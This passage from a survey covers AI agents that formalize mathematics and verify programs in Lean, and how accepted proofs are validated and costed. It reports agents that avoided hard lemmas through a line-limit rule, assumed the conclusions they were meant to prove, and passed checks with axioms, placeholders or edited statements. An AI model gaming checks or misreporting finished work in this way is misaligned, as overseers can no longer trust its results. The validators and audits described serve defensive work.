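Working on separate files also led to a lot of duplication. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This makes the proof harder to maintain and reuse, but doesn't affect its correctness.

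### Sharing one file

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, let agents share a single Lean file but restrict which part each one can edit. The file serves as the blueprint, and four kinds of agents work on it:

- The blueprinter reads the paper and writes the definitions and statements, with placeholders for the proofs.
- The reviewer compares the target theorems with the ones the researchers supplied. It can report problems but can't edit anything.
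- Each worker proves one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs.
- The refiner fixes problems that affect several lemmas.

Before a worker attempts a proof, it looks for mistakes in the statement and tries simple counterexamples. It can then change the proof and add helper lemmas just before it. The editing tool rejects any other change to the Lean code, including to the statement of the worker's own lemma. Since workers never edit the same lines, the harness can merge their changes in any order. Over three runs, it merged 135 changes without a conflict.

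The runs formalized seven target theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős:

| Problems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Agent time on the critical path | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1051 and two generalizations | 111 | 11.6 hours | $257 |
| 1196 | 44 | 11.5 hours | $189 |
| 164 and 1217 | 103 | 40.7 hours | $624 |

The critical path is the longest sequence of steps that had to happen one after another, so more agents wouldn't have shortened it. The times exclude waits for the automated checks on each change, and the first run took about three days altogether. Aristotle, which received the same material, left gaps in both papers after 40 and 24 hours.

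The agents worked without human help during these runs, but the researchers had used earlier runs to improve the harness. At first they had turned off Lean's heartbeat limit, and some proofs stalled in long automatic searches until an outside timeout stopped the whole build. With a fixed limit, such a search failed quickly and affected only its own lemma.

An earlier version of the harness spent about twelve days on the first paper without proving any of the targets, and its final file still had 26 gaps. Its refiner couldn't read the paper, and when a lemma failed, it invented new machinery that took the proof further from the original argument. Workers could also reject a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a set number of lines, and some used this rule to avoid difficult work. Zhang and colleagues changed the refiner's access to the paper and the rejection rule at the same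 time, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

LeanMarathon also failed to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The argument relies on algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks, and the blueprinter substituted a dummy record for a number field. The file compiled, but the run got stuck because later steps needed the properties of an actual number field. The agents in the Fermat project built a great deal of missing theory, so such gaps needn't stop a project, but the plan has to include that work from the start.

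### Proofs that compile but don't fit together

A longer project shows that counting finished proofs can be misleading. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, formalized part of a major result in quantum complexity theory. MIP* = RE concerns a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The part they formalized analyses a test of whether the provers' answers are consistent with a low-degree polynomial.

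The FormalFlow system keeps the paper, the blueprint, the Lean code and the list of open tasks in one GitHub repository. Agents work on separate copies, and review agents compare each proposed change with the paper. People set the milestones, decided what to do when the proof and the paper differed, and audited the final theorem and its definitions. The project took 63 days, and agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean.

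On 29 April, only one `sorry` remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 declarations in the blueprint still weren't fully formalized. Some agents had made a lemma compile by assuming what it was supposed to construct. A count of `sorry` doesn't include this kind of gap, because it is in the lemma's hypotheses rather than its proof.

One lemma was supposed to provide quantum measurements close to a given one, on the same mathematical space. An early version allowed a trivial measurement on an unrelated one-dimensional space. That version compiled, but it couldn't be used in the next stage of the proof.

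To fix such problems, the team had agents compare the whole repository with the paper and restore the intended statements. This raised the number of `sorry` placeholders from one to ten, and the last one closed on 23 May. A prover that measured progress by this count would have rejected these repairs.

The team also added an automatic check for names that agents tended to give to unproved assumptions. When the team ran the final version of this check on older versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May onward, when the team started using it. The check only catches familiar patterns, so the review agents still had to look for new ones. Those agents always received their instructions from a protected copy, so an agent couldn't weaken the rules for reviewing its own work.

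The paper being formalized was sometimes wrong. For instance, it required a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d the degree, but the proof needs k ≥ 400md. An agent could make such a proof work by adding a hypothesis, but that would change the theorem. FormalFlow therefore had agents write a note explaining the discrepancy, and people decided whether to correct the paper or repair the formalization.

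Lu and colleagues then formalized another part of MIP* = RE in 298.5 hours of working time, or about twelve and a half days. They now had a working library, a tested process and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so we can't attribute the speedup to any one of these.

### How closely to direct the agents

LeanMarathon assigns every worker a specific lemma, but Axiom Math gave more freedom to the agents that formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company imposed only a partial hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel. They turned about 7,654 pages into roughly 16 million lines of Lean.

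Large formalizations can evidently succeed with different amounts of direction. LeanMarathon, FormalFlow and the Fermat project all keep the current statements and their dependencies in a shared record outside any model's context, and all use Lean to check each proof before it is added. For a new project, setting up the record and the check first seems more important than deciding exactly how to divide the agents into roles.

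### What to recheck after a change

How much work a change causes depends on what changed:

| Edit | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A proof, with the same statement | Only that proof |
| A lemma's statement | The lemma's own proof and every proof that uses the lemma |
| A definition | Every statement and proof that depends on it, directly or through other definitions |

If a lemma's statement changes but a theorem that uses it still compiles, rechecking can stop there, because the theorem's statement hasn't changed. Lean's build system recompiles whole files, so it usually does more work than this. Prove2Me avoids much of the extra work by keeping statements and proofs in separate files.

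Rewriting the formula in `squares` as a·a + b·b + c·c changes nothing mathematically, and the proof with `unfold` and `nlinarith` still works. Dropping c² makes the theorem false, for example when all three variables are 1, so the proof fails. Adding 1 to the formula weakens the theorem, but the proof still compiles. After a definition is edited, someone therefore has to reread the statements that use it, even if their proofs still compile.

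When LeanMarathon's refiner changes the blueprint, it must keep any existing proof that still compiles exactly as it is. If a proof no longer compiles, the refiner replaces the whole proof with a placeholder, and a worker has to prove the lemma again. In the longest run, the refiner replaced 12 finished proofs this way.

The rule prevents the refiner from making hurried changes to proofs while it works on the statements. But most successful repairs in the earlier experiments kept substantial parts of the failed proof, so giving the new worker the old proof as a starting point would probably save work.

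On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a statement, so a correction has to be a new theorem. In one project, an agent based a proof on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new lemma with the missing boundary condition and used that instead. Proofs that don't depend on the false lemma are unaffected.

New versions of Lean and Mathlib can break many proofs at once. When the Fermat proof moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repair. The rest carried over unchanged, but only a full recheck could show which ones.

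Reuse is simplest when a project only adds new material. LeanMarathon started its third run from the finished file for problem 1196. It kept all 59 definitions, lemmas and theorems unchanged and added 145 more.

### Proving that a program is correct

Software verification depends on project context even more than mathematics does, because every program introduces its own functions. Here the prover is given a program and its specification, and has to show that they match. The proof does not establish that the specification is what its author intended.

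A typical specification has a precondition P, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition Q, which relates the input to the result. For a program C, the theorem to prove is

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

Take a function that adds up a list of natural numbers by keeping a running total, as a loop would. The specification says that it must agree with a simpler recursive definition:

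```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

def sumLoop : List Nat → Nat → Nat
  | [], acc => acc
  | x :: xs, acc => sumLoop xs (acc + x)

theorem sumLoop_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    sumLoop xs 0 = total xs := by
  sorry
```

The notation `x :: xs` means a list with first element x and remaining elements xs. Both functions call themselves on the rest of the list, so the natural method is induction on the list. The case for the empty list is easy. For a longer list, the induction hypothesis and the goal are

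```
ih : sumLoop xs 0 = total xs
⊢ sumLoop xs (0 + x) = x + total xs
```

The hypothesis is only about a running total of 0, but after the first step the running total is x. Changing the tactics won't help, because the statement is too weak for the induction. The prover needs an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. In this case, the final result always equals the running total so far plus the sum of the remaining numbers:

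```lean
theorem sumLoop_acc (xs : List Nat) (acc : Nat) :
    sumLoop xs acc = acc + total xs := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [sumLoop, total]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [sumLoop, total]
    rw [ih]
    omega
```

The words `generalizing acc` make the induction hypothesis available for every running total. In the second case, the prover uses the hypothesis with `acc + x`, and `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, finishes the proof. The original theorem is the special case where the running total starts at 0, so `simp [sumLoop_acc]` proves it. Finding the invariant was the difficult part because neither the program nor the specification contains it.

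If a program has an `if`, the proof usually splits into a case for each branch, with the branch's condition as an extra hypothesis. Memory safety adds a proof obligation for every access. Reading `arr[i]` is safe only if i is less than the length of the array. If a loop reads `arr[i]` while i < n, and the precondition guarantees that n is at most the array's length, the obligation follows immediately. If the loop reads `arr[i + 1]` instead, the proof fails when n equals the length and i reaches n − 1, because the program would then read past the end.

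### Results on program proofs

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the skeleton method to such theorems. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split a theorem into lemmas and then prove them with a repair loop. Before trying to prove the lemmas, the system tests each one on random inputs and discards the split if it finds a counterexample.

To compare the remaining splits, the system counts the logical and program operations in each statement. If the original theorem has d(G) of them and the lemmas have d(L₁), …, d(Lₖ), the score is

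max(1 − D / d(G), 0), where D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

D is a smoothed version of the largest count, and T controls the smoothing. One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the only element of a list that isn't repeated. Its theorem has 18 operations, and splitting it gives two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operations. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54.

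The score favours splits into smaller statements, but induction often needs a larger statement. The invariant for `sumLoop` contains an extra variable and an addition, so a split that uses it would score zero. The prover could still find the invariant later while writing the proof, but the score wouldn't help it do so.

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the best of the other systems tested. The systems didn't have equal compute, since the others had 128 attempts per task, while Goedel-Code-Prover could revise each lemma up to 128 times. But splitting theorems into lemmas clearly helped. On the benchmark Verina, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.6% of tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split the theorems first.

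Random testing also found 47 tasks in which the program didn't meet its specification. GPT-5.2 had written the programs for 24 of them, and people had checked those programs by hand. Testing a theorem before trying to prove it takes little compute and can avoid using an entire proof budget on one that is false.

These tasks each involve a single procedure, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) also includes a test on a real repository. Its system splits verification problems recursively, repairs the parts and stops attempts that aren't making progress. On a small set of programming tasks, the system had a success rate of 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for direct repair using the same model. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks on Verina. Results remained weak on the repository test, Dalek-Bench, which uses Lean proofs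 about a cryptography library written in Rust. Tan concludes that the system needs better ways to judge progress and use its tools.

A strong model may not need an elaborate system for isolated functions. Yao found that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 specifications in a plain agent loop with up to 50 model calls, although it wrote the programs as well as the proofs. Yao then added two kinds of tree search, one that branches from partial proofs and one that branches from an agent's full working context. Branching from contexts solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than the plain loop and used fewer tokens. The plain loop did better on the hardest tasks, where working without interruption helped.

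## Deciding whether an accepted proof counts

All of these systems rely on Lean to confirm that a proof is finished, but a file can compile without proving the original theorem. Anyone building such a system therefore needs a validator to test every accepted proof. No validator can check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, so a person has to do that.

### How a file can compile without proving the target

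Lean accepts this version of the running example without an error or a warning:

```lean
axiom two_mul_le (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2

theorem products_le_squares (a b c : ℝ) :
    a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 := by
  linarith [two_mul_le a b, two_mul_le b c, two_mul_le c a]
```

The first line makes the two-variable inequality an axiom, so Lean assumes it without proof. This inequality is true, but Lean would also accept a false axiom, which could be used to prove anything.

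Other defects are easier to miss. If a `sorry` remains in a helper lemma, Lean warns about the lemma but shows the main theorem as proved. A prover can also change the theorem's statement, or weaken it by editing a definition that the statement uses, such as `squares` in the previous section. A Lean file can also contain programs that run during compilation, and these can interfere with the check.

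Whether a proof that uses compiled evaluation counts depends on the rules. The tactic `decide` proves a statement by calculating whether it is true, and the kernel checks the calculation. For long calculations, `native_decide` runs compiled code instead, and Lean adds the result as an axiom. The calculation is usually right, but the proof relies on Lean's whole compiler and on any faster code that a library substitutes for its own definitions.

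The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. This makes sense even without any intent to cheat, because a long search keeps whatever passes the test, including proofs that pass only because of a gap in it.

Suppose that in each round the model writes a real proof with probability p, and a defective one that the test accepts with probability q. If the search stops at the first accepted proof, that proof is defective with probability

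q / (p + q).

Suppose each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance, q, of producing a defective proof that the checker accepts, and a chance p of producing a valid one. On an easy theorem with p = 0.2, about one accepted proof in 2,000 is defective. On a theorem so hard that p is also 1 in 10,000, about half of accepted proofs are defective. If the theorem is false, every accepted proof is defective, and the chance of getting at least one grows from 0.5% in 50 rounds to 63% in 10,000.

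q can also rise during a run, since each rejection gives the model information about what the test catches. Moalla and colleagues try to limit this in h1's reflection step. If the prover has tried to use a placeholder or a new axiom in place of a finished proof, the step's summary must record that this failed and must not recommend it.

### The validation procedure

h1's validation follows these steps:

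1. Compile the original statement separately, with fixed versions of Lean and its libraries, and store the result where the prover can't reach it.
2. Compile the submitted source file in a fresh sandbox with no network access and read-only libraries. Ignore any compiled files from the prover's own workspace.
3. Compare the two compiled files. The target theorem must have the same name and type in both, and the original definitions must be unchanged.
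4. List every axiom that the proof uses, directly or through other lemmas, and reject the proof if any of them is not on the permitted list.
5. Replay the new definitions and proofs through the kernel, outside the process that compiled them.

The comparison uses compiled files because a submission can redefine notation so that the same text means something else. The list of permitted axioms normally has three entries: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (which Lean needs for quotients). A leftover `sorry` appears as `sorryAx` in the list of axioms the proof uses, which also shows added axioms and compiled evaluation. In the example above, that list would include `two_mul_le`.

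If validation times out, h1 rejects the proof and lets the model revise it. Li and colleagues similarly count a MerLean-Prover run as unfinished if its final audit fails, even when the file compiles.

The rules for accepting a proof can change how many of a system's proofs count, as they did for AxProverBase. According to Requena and colleagues, its review stage looks for `sorry`, added axioms and tactics that only suggest a proof before the second model checks for cheating. When Moalla and colleagues audited their own runs of AxProverBase, they barred `native_decide`, which removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs. Those proofs weren't necessarily wrong, but h1's validator would have rejected them, so counting them would have given AxProverBase an advantage in the comparison.

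### SafeVerify, Comparator and verify_proof

Three existing tools cover most of this procedure. All of them compare the proof with a reference statement and restrict its axioms, but they differ in how much they leave to the harness:

| | SafeVerify | Comparator | verify_proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two compiled files | Source files | Source code sent to a web service |
| Protection from code in the proof | The harness has to isolate compilation | Built-in sandbox | Limited, because it trusts the Lean environment |
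| Disproofs | Supported | Need a separate file stating the negation | Optional setting |

Comparator comes from the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean. It builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it to a data format, then checks the exported proof outside the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for cases such as competitions with large prizes. Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify, although they had to build the isolated compilation themselves, because it supports disproofs and because Comparator's sandbox didn't work on their computing cluster.

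Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, part of the AXLE service, is the easiest to set up. Its documentation warns that a determined adversary can get an invalid proof past it, and recommends additional tools for untrusted code. One setting lets the caller list lemmas that may contain `sorry`, but the tool then misses errors inside those lemmas. This is useful for testing a proof skeleton, but the list should be empty for the final check. Requests are limited to 15 minutes, which could rule out some long proofs.

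A prover could use verify_proof to screen candidates and one of the other two for the final decision. Giving the model the validator's verdict during the search is useful, as the Claude Code experiments showed, but the model may also find gaps in that validator. An important result is worth checking with a second validator that was not used in the search.

### When the statement is wrong

A proof can pass all of these checks and still answer the wrong question. One example is the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The conjecture says that if a smooth four-dimensional manifold is homotopy equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere (roughly, if each can be continuously deformed into the other, allowing stretching and collapsing), then the two are the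 same as smooth manifolds.

Textbooks usually require a manifold to be Hausdorff, which means that any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. In Lean, this is a separate condition called `T2Space`. The version of the conjecture in Formal Conjectures left it out, so the formal statement also covered non-Hausdorff spaces, which the original conjecture was not about.

One such space consists of the sphere and a second copy of an open region of it, glued to the sphere along only half of the region. Each point on the edge of the glued half exists twice, once on the sphere and once on the copy, and every neighborhood of one overlaps every neighborhood of the other. The space still looks flat near every point. The loose half can slide back into the glued half, so the space is homotopy equivalent to the sphere. But it isn't homeomorphic to the sphere, because the sphere is Hausdorff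 and this space is not.

The statement as written was therefore false, and h1 found a short disproof, which Lean correctly accepted. But the disproof doesn't settle the actual conjecture. The maintainers' correction adds the missing condition and a Lean counterexample to the old version.

Letting a prover attempt the negation of a theorem as well as the theorem itself is useful because a disproof can reveal an error in the formal statement, just as disproving a subgoal reveals a bad plan. If a model refutes a conjecture in a few lines after it has resisted experts for decades, the formal statement is the first thing to check. The counterexample usually shows which condition is missing.

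Moalla and colleagues found several faulty statements by running h1 on 236 targets marked as open. In one conjecture about graphs, the formal version used the degrees of the graph instead of those of its complement, which has exactly the edges the graph lacks. The researchers corrected this statement and another from the same collection, and h1 then proved both, which are two of the eight open problems it settled.

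Disproofs reveal a misformalization only when it makes the statement false. If it makes the statement too weak, the prover may prove the statement, as it could with the version of the running example that lacks the last product. The formal version of Erdős problem 507, about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, allowed the same point to be used twice. This gives a "triangle" of area zero, so the formal problem was much easier than the real one. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is therefore as suspect as a short disproof.

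Problems that ask for an answer have a similar weakness. If the task is to find all x with x² = 4, a prover could define its answer as "the set of all x with x² = 4" and prove that this is correct. Axiom Math's tool doesn't check the form of an answer, because there is no precise rule for what counts as a solution. Moalla and colleagues avoid this weakness by fixing the answer in advance or requiring a specific object with the right properties, and they exclude problems where neither works.

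Faulty statements also affect benchmark scores. Using GPT-5.5, h1 initially solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected some statements, including problem A5 from 2013, one of the two that h1 had missed. h1 then made eight new attempts at each of the two problems and solved the corrected A5 seven times and the other once. A perfect score on the current version is therefore not directly comparable with 670 on the old one, and anyone reporting a score should state the benchmark version.

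### What trust in the kernel rests on

If the statement is right and the validator accepts the proof, the remaining risk is mostly that a bug in the kernel let an invalid proof through. This risk matters more when nobody can read the proof. For example, if a language model produced an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have to rely on the kernel because they couldn't check the argument themselves.

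Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said that no human understood the proof yet. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this proof.

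**Is the statement correct?** Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis into the library. With that definition, the reference statement for a validator is very short. A collection of formal problems from the American Institute of Mathematics has it in this form:

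```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

People can read this line and the definitions behind it, even though they can't read the proof.

Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded a rebuild on an isolated machine that matched the original across more than 61 billion bytes.

**Does it prove that exact statement?** Comparator confirmed that it does. The proof uses only the three standard axioms.

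**Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** This is the hardest question, because kernels do have bugs. In July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could have let a malicious file prove a false theorem. Checking with Comparator was not affected. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard had looked for this kind of exploit in the Fermat proof by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found roughly 100 such lines out of 13 million, few enough for a person to read.

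For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used kernels that other people had written independently. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another, so a false proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each. The checks ran on an exported file that contains no executable code:

- **The official kernel** accepted every module. Its replay of the complete exported proof was still running on 22 November.
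- **nanoda**, an independent kernel, accepted the complete export in 28 minutes using 80 threads.
- **lean4lean**, another separate checker, passed all 175,187 modules, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).
- **con-leche and con-ron** also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

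Independent kernels protect against programming mistakes, but they would all share any flaw in Lean's logic. The formal proofs for con-leche and con-ron also address that risk. They still need assumptions, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

Most provers don't need this many checks for a benchmark problem. But if nanoda can check 17 million lines in under half an hour, running a second kernel on a surprising result takes little time compared with the search that produced it.

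## Measuring how success grows with samples and cost

Most provers solve more problems with more attempts or a larger budget. A benchmark score therefore means little unless readers know how much work the prover did, and developers measure that work in several incompatible ways.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a prover solves in at least one of k independent attempts. For a single problem, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Evaluators have to estimate p. If a prover makes n = 16 attempts at a problem and c = 4 succeed, they can estimate p as 4/16, which gives 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68 for pass@4. This method gives too low a result on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

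The standard estimator avoids this bias. It considers every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and takes the share of groups with at least one success. There are C(n, k) groups, of which C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the example, this is 1 − 495/1,820 ≈ 0.73. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its problems. The method works only for k up to n. The groups also overlap, so 1,820 groups don't give the precision of 1,820 separate experiments.

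Moalla and colleagues used this estimator for h1, with 16 attempts at each of six open Erdős problems. Pass@1 was 68.8%, pass@3 was 79.7%, pass@6 was 82.9% and pass@10 was 83.3%. The average can't exceed 83.3%, or five sixths, because all 16 attempts at problem 125 timed out and the estimator gives that problem a zero for every k. In general, 16 failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, since they would occur about 5% of the time even if p were 0.17. But these failures all had the same cause, so more attempts with the same Lean interface probably wouldn't have helped.

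Pass@k counts every theorem that at least one of k runs solved, so it can be higher than the score of the best run. Four h1 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on FormalQualBench solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of the 23 theorems. The average was 6.75 and the best score was 8. Pass@4 would be higher than 8 if any of the other three runs solved a theorem that the best run missed.

### Why benchmark curves rise slowly

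For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with k. Benchmark scores usually rise much more slowly because they average over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001:

| Attempts | Easier half solved | Harder half solved | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 50% |
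| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

After ten attempts, the prover has solved nearly all of the easier half of the problems. The next 90 attempts raise the success rate by only about four percentage points, because halving the chance of failing on a harder problem takes 693 attempts. Another 900 attempts would add 27 points, so someone who stopped at 100 might wrongly conclude that the prover had reached its limit.

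A small sample can't distinguish these hard problems from impossible ones. Requena and colleagues used 50 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for single proofs written without feedback. If each sample has probability p = 0.001 of being correct, 50 samples contain a correct proof only about 5% of the time. The flat curves therefore show that sampling was inefficient, but the models may still have been able to solve the remaining problems.

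### What counts as one attempt

The number of attempts, k, is useful for comparing a system with itself but not with other systems, because an attempt can mean different things in different systems. One attempt by AxProverBase can contain 50 rounds of writing and checking a proof. Goedel-Architect splits theorems into lemmas, and one attempt on PutnamBench starts with one blueprint and allows up to 16 revisions of it. The prover can also retry each lemma up to four times. Both systems' results are reported as pass@1.

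A single attempt by Hilbert, which splits theorems recursively, can take thousands of model calls. In a run with strictly one attempt per PutnamBench problem, Varambally and colleagues measured an average of 5,352 model calls per successful proof. The median was 817, so a few hard problems used much of the compute. Hilbert solved 55.9% of the problems in that run, close to AxProverBase's 54.7% at pass@1, but the two systems used different amounts of work per attempt.

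It is hard to tell how many more tokens Hilbert uses than AxProverBase. Requena and colleagues report 4.2 million tokens per problem for AxProverBase and 1.88 billion for Hilbert, but Varambally and colleagues report 24.4 million for Hilbert, averaged over successful proofs. Both Hilbert figures could be correct for the same measure only if each failed problem used over 4 billion tokens, so the papers were probably counting different things.

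Hilbert's best-known result, 462 of 660 problems solved, came from a separate run with repeated attempts. Varambally and colleagues didn't track compute for that run. Other papers list the result as pass@1840, but that number is a poor measure of compute because a single attempt can involve thousands of model calls.

### Tokens, checks, hours and dollars

Ideally, a comparison would use the number of arithmetic operations each system performed. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely publish enough information to calculate this, so evaluators have to use other measures.

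Token counts don't reflect the price differences between types of token. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, Moalla and colleagues used prices per million tokens of $0.28 for output, $0.14 for new input and $0.0028 for cached input, so an output token costs 100 times as much as a cached input token.

A system that uses more tokens can still cost less. On the 51 Putnam problems that h1 solved using Gemini 3 Flash but AxProverBase didn't solve, h1 used 23.8 million tokens per problem, compared with 10.2 million for AxProverBase. But because most of h1's tokens were cached input, it cost about $5 per problem, compared with $20 for AxProverBase.

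Counting calls to the checker leaves out the model's computation between them. A tactic search may check millions of short tactics from a small model, while h1 may check a few dozen edits from a large one. Each check can also take anywhere from a fraction of a second to many minutes.

GPU time is a suitable measure for a model that runs on its developer's own hardware. Requena and colleagues list Seed-Prover 1.5 with a budget of 10 H20-days per problem, meaning ten days on one of Nvidia's H20 chips or the equivalent on several. Average use may be lower than this budget. H20-days can't be compared directly with time on another chip. Users of a commercial model usually can't see how much GPU time their requests use.

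Elapsed time depends on how many processes run in parallel and how fast the provider responds. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, first with up to 50 turns between reflections and then with up to 200. Both runs solved all six at nearly the same cost, $8.33 and $8.07 per problem, but the first took 285 minutes in total and the second took 160.

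Dollar cost combines input, output and caching in a single number, so it is probably the most useful measure for someone choosing a prover. But prices change and partly reflect the provider's business decisions. An output token from GPT-5.5 costs over 100 times as much as one from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Finding out which of two harnesses is more efficient requires running both with the same model and prices.

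Some dollar figures are also estimates. The h1 team ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own hardware and had no record of cached input. The team calculated from the text repeated at the start of successive prompts that about 92% of the input could have come from a cache. Without caching, the estimated input cost would have been roughly ten times higher.

Flat subscription fees also make cost harder to measure. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested Theo on 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems and solved all of them, at about $5 per problem on a $200 subscription. That is what the user pays, but the same tokens bought individually could cost quite a different amount. Because the problems were a random sample, the perfect score supports a solve rate of at least 91.3% on the full benchmark, with 95% confidence.

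### Which attempts the average includes

Even with fixed prices, the cost per problem depends on how one treats failures. In an invented example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt solves a problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, and fails after spending $100 with probability 0.1. A user can run one attempt, or run two in parallel and stop both when either finds a proof.

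With one attempt, the average cost of a success is (0.8 × $1 + 0.1 × $100) / 0.9 = $12. With two, there are three possible outcomes:

- At least one attempt succeeds quickly, with probability 0.96. The search costs $2.
- Neither succeeds quickly but at least one succeeds slowly, with probability 0.03. The search costs $200.
- Both fail, with probability 0.01. The search again costs $200.

The average cost of a successful search is then (0.96 × $2 + 0.03 × $200) / 0.99 = $8. Including the failures gives different figures:

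| Measure | One attempt | Two in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 99% |
| Average cost of successful searches | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| Average cost of all searches | $20.80 | $9.92 |
| Total cost divided by problems solved | $23.11 | $10.02 |

Running two attempts is cheaper here because a quick success usually stops the other attempt before it becomes expensive. Averaging only over successes misses much of this saving because it excludes the $100 failures that a second attempt often prevents.

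In Goedel-Architect's pass@1 run on PutnamBench, Chung and colleagues spent $294 on 672 problems and solved 508. They report an average cost of $0.21 for solved problems, $1.14 for unsolved ones and $0.44 overall. Dividing the total cost by the number solved gives $0.58 per solved problem. The $0.21 average excludes the money spent on unsolved problems, which was nearly two thirds of the total.

Choosing the best run after the fact has a similar effect. On the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 in one run, at $25.97 per problem. With four attempts per problem, it solved all 12 at $105.82. Moalla and colleagues also report that the best of six attempts solved all 12 at $29.01, but that figure counts only the successful attempts, which a user can't identify in advance.

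A cost curve avoids some of these problems by showing results at many budgets. For each limit on spending per problem, Moalla and colleagues count the problems h1 solved within it and average the spending over all problems, counting no more than the limit for any one problem. Suppose a prover solves one problem for $2 and another for $10, and spends $50 on a third without solving it. With a limit of $5, it solves one problem at an average cost of ($2 + $5 + $5) / 3 = $4. With a limit of $20, it solves two at an average cost of $10.67.

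A single recorded run is enough to plot the whole curve if the prover would have behaved the same way under a lower limit. That assumption is reasonable for h1, whose prompt describes the model's compute as effectively unlimited, but it would be wrong for a prover that divides up its budget at the start.

### What PutnamBench proofs have cost

The table lists published PutnamBench results in date order. Moalla and colleagues report the figures for Humanfia, a loop that restarts a coding agent with a reviewer's comments, and for Goedel-Architect's July result.

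| System | Date | Solved | Cost per problem | Basis of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 of 660 | about $244 | outside estimate from another run |
| Aleph | November 2025 | 500 of 660 | $23 | solved problems |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 87.9% | not in dollars | budget of 10 H20-days |
| Aleph | December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54 | solved problems |
| Aleph | January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 | solved problems |
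| Goedel-Architect, pass@1 | June 2026 | 508 of 672 | $0.44 | all problems |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs, pass@4 | June 2026 | 597 of 672 | $1.47 | all problems |
| Goedel-Architect with Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | 642 of 672 | $5.80 | as reported |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 | leaves out attempts before statements were corrected |
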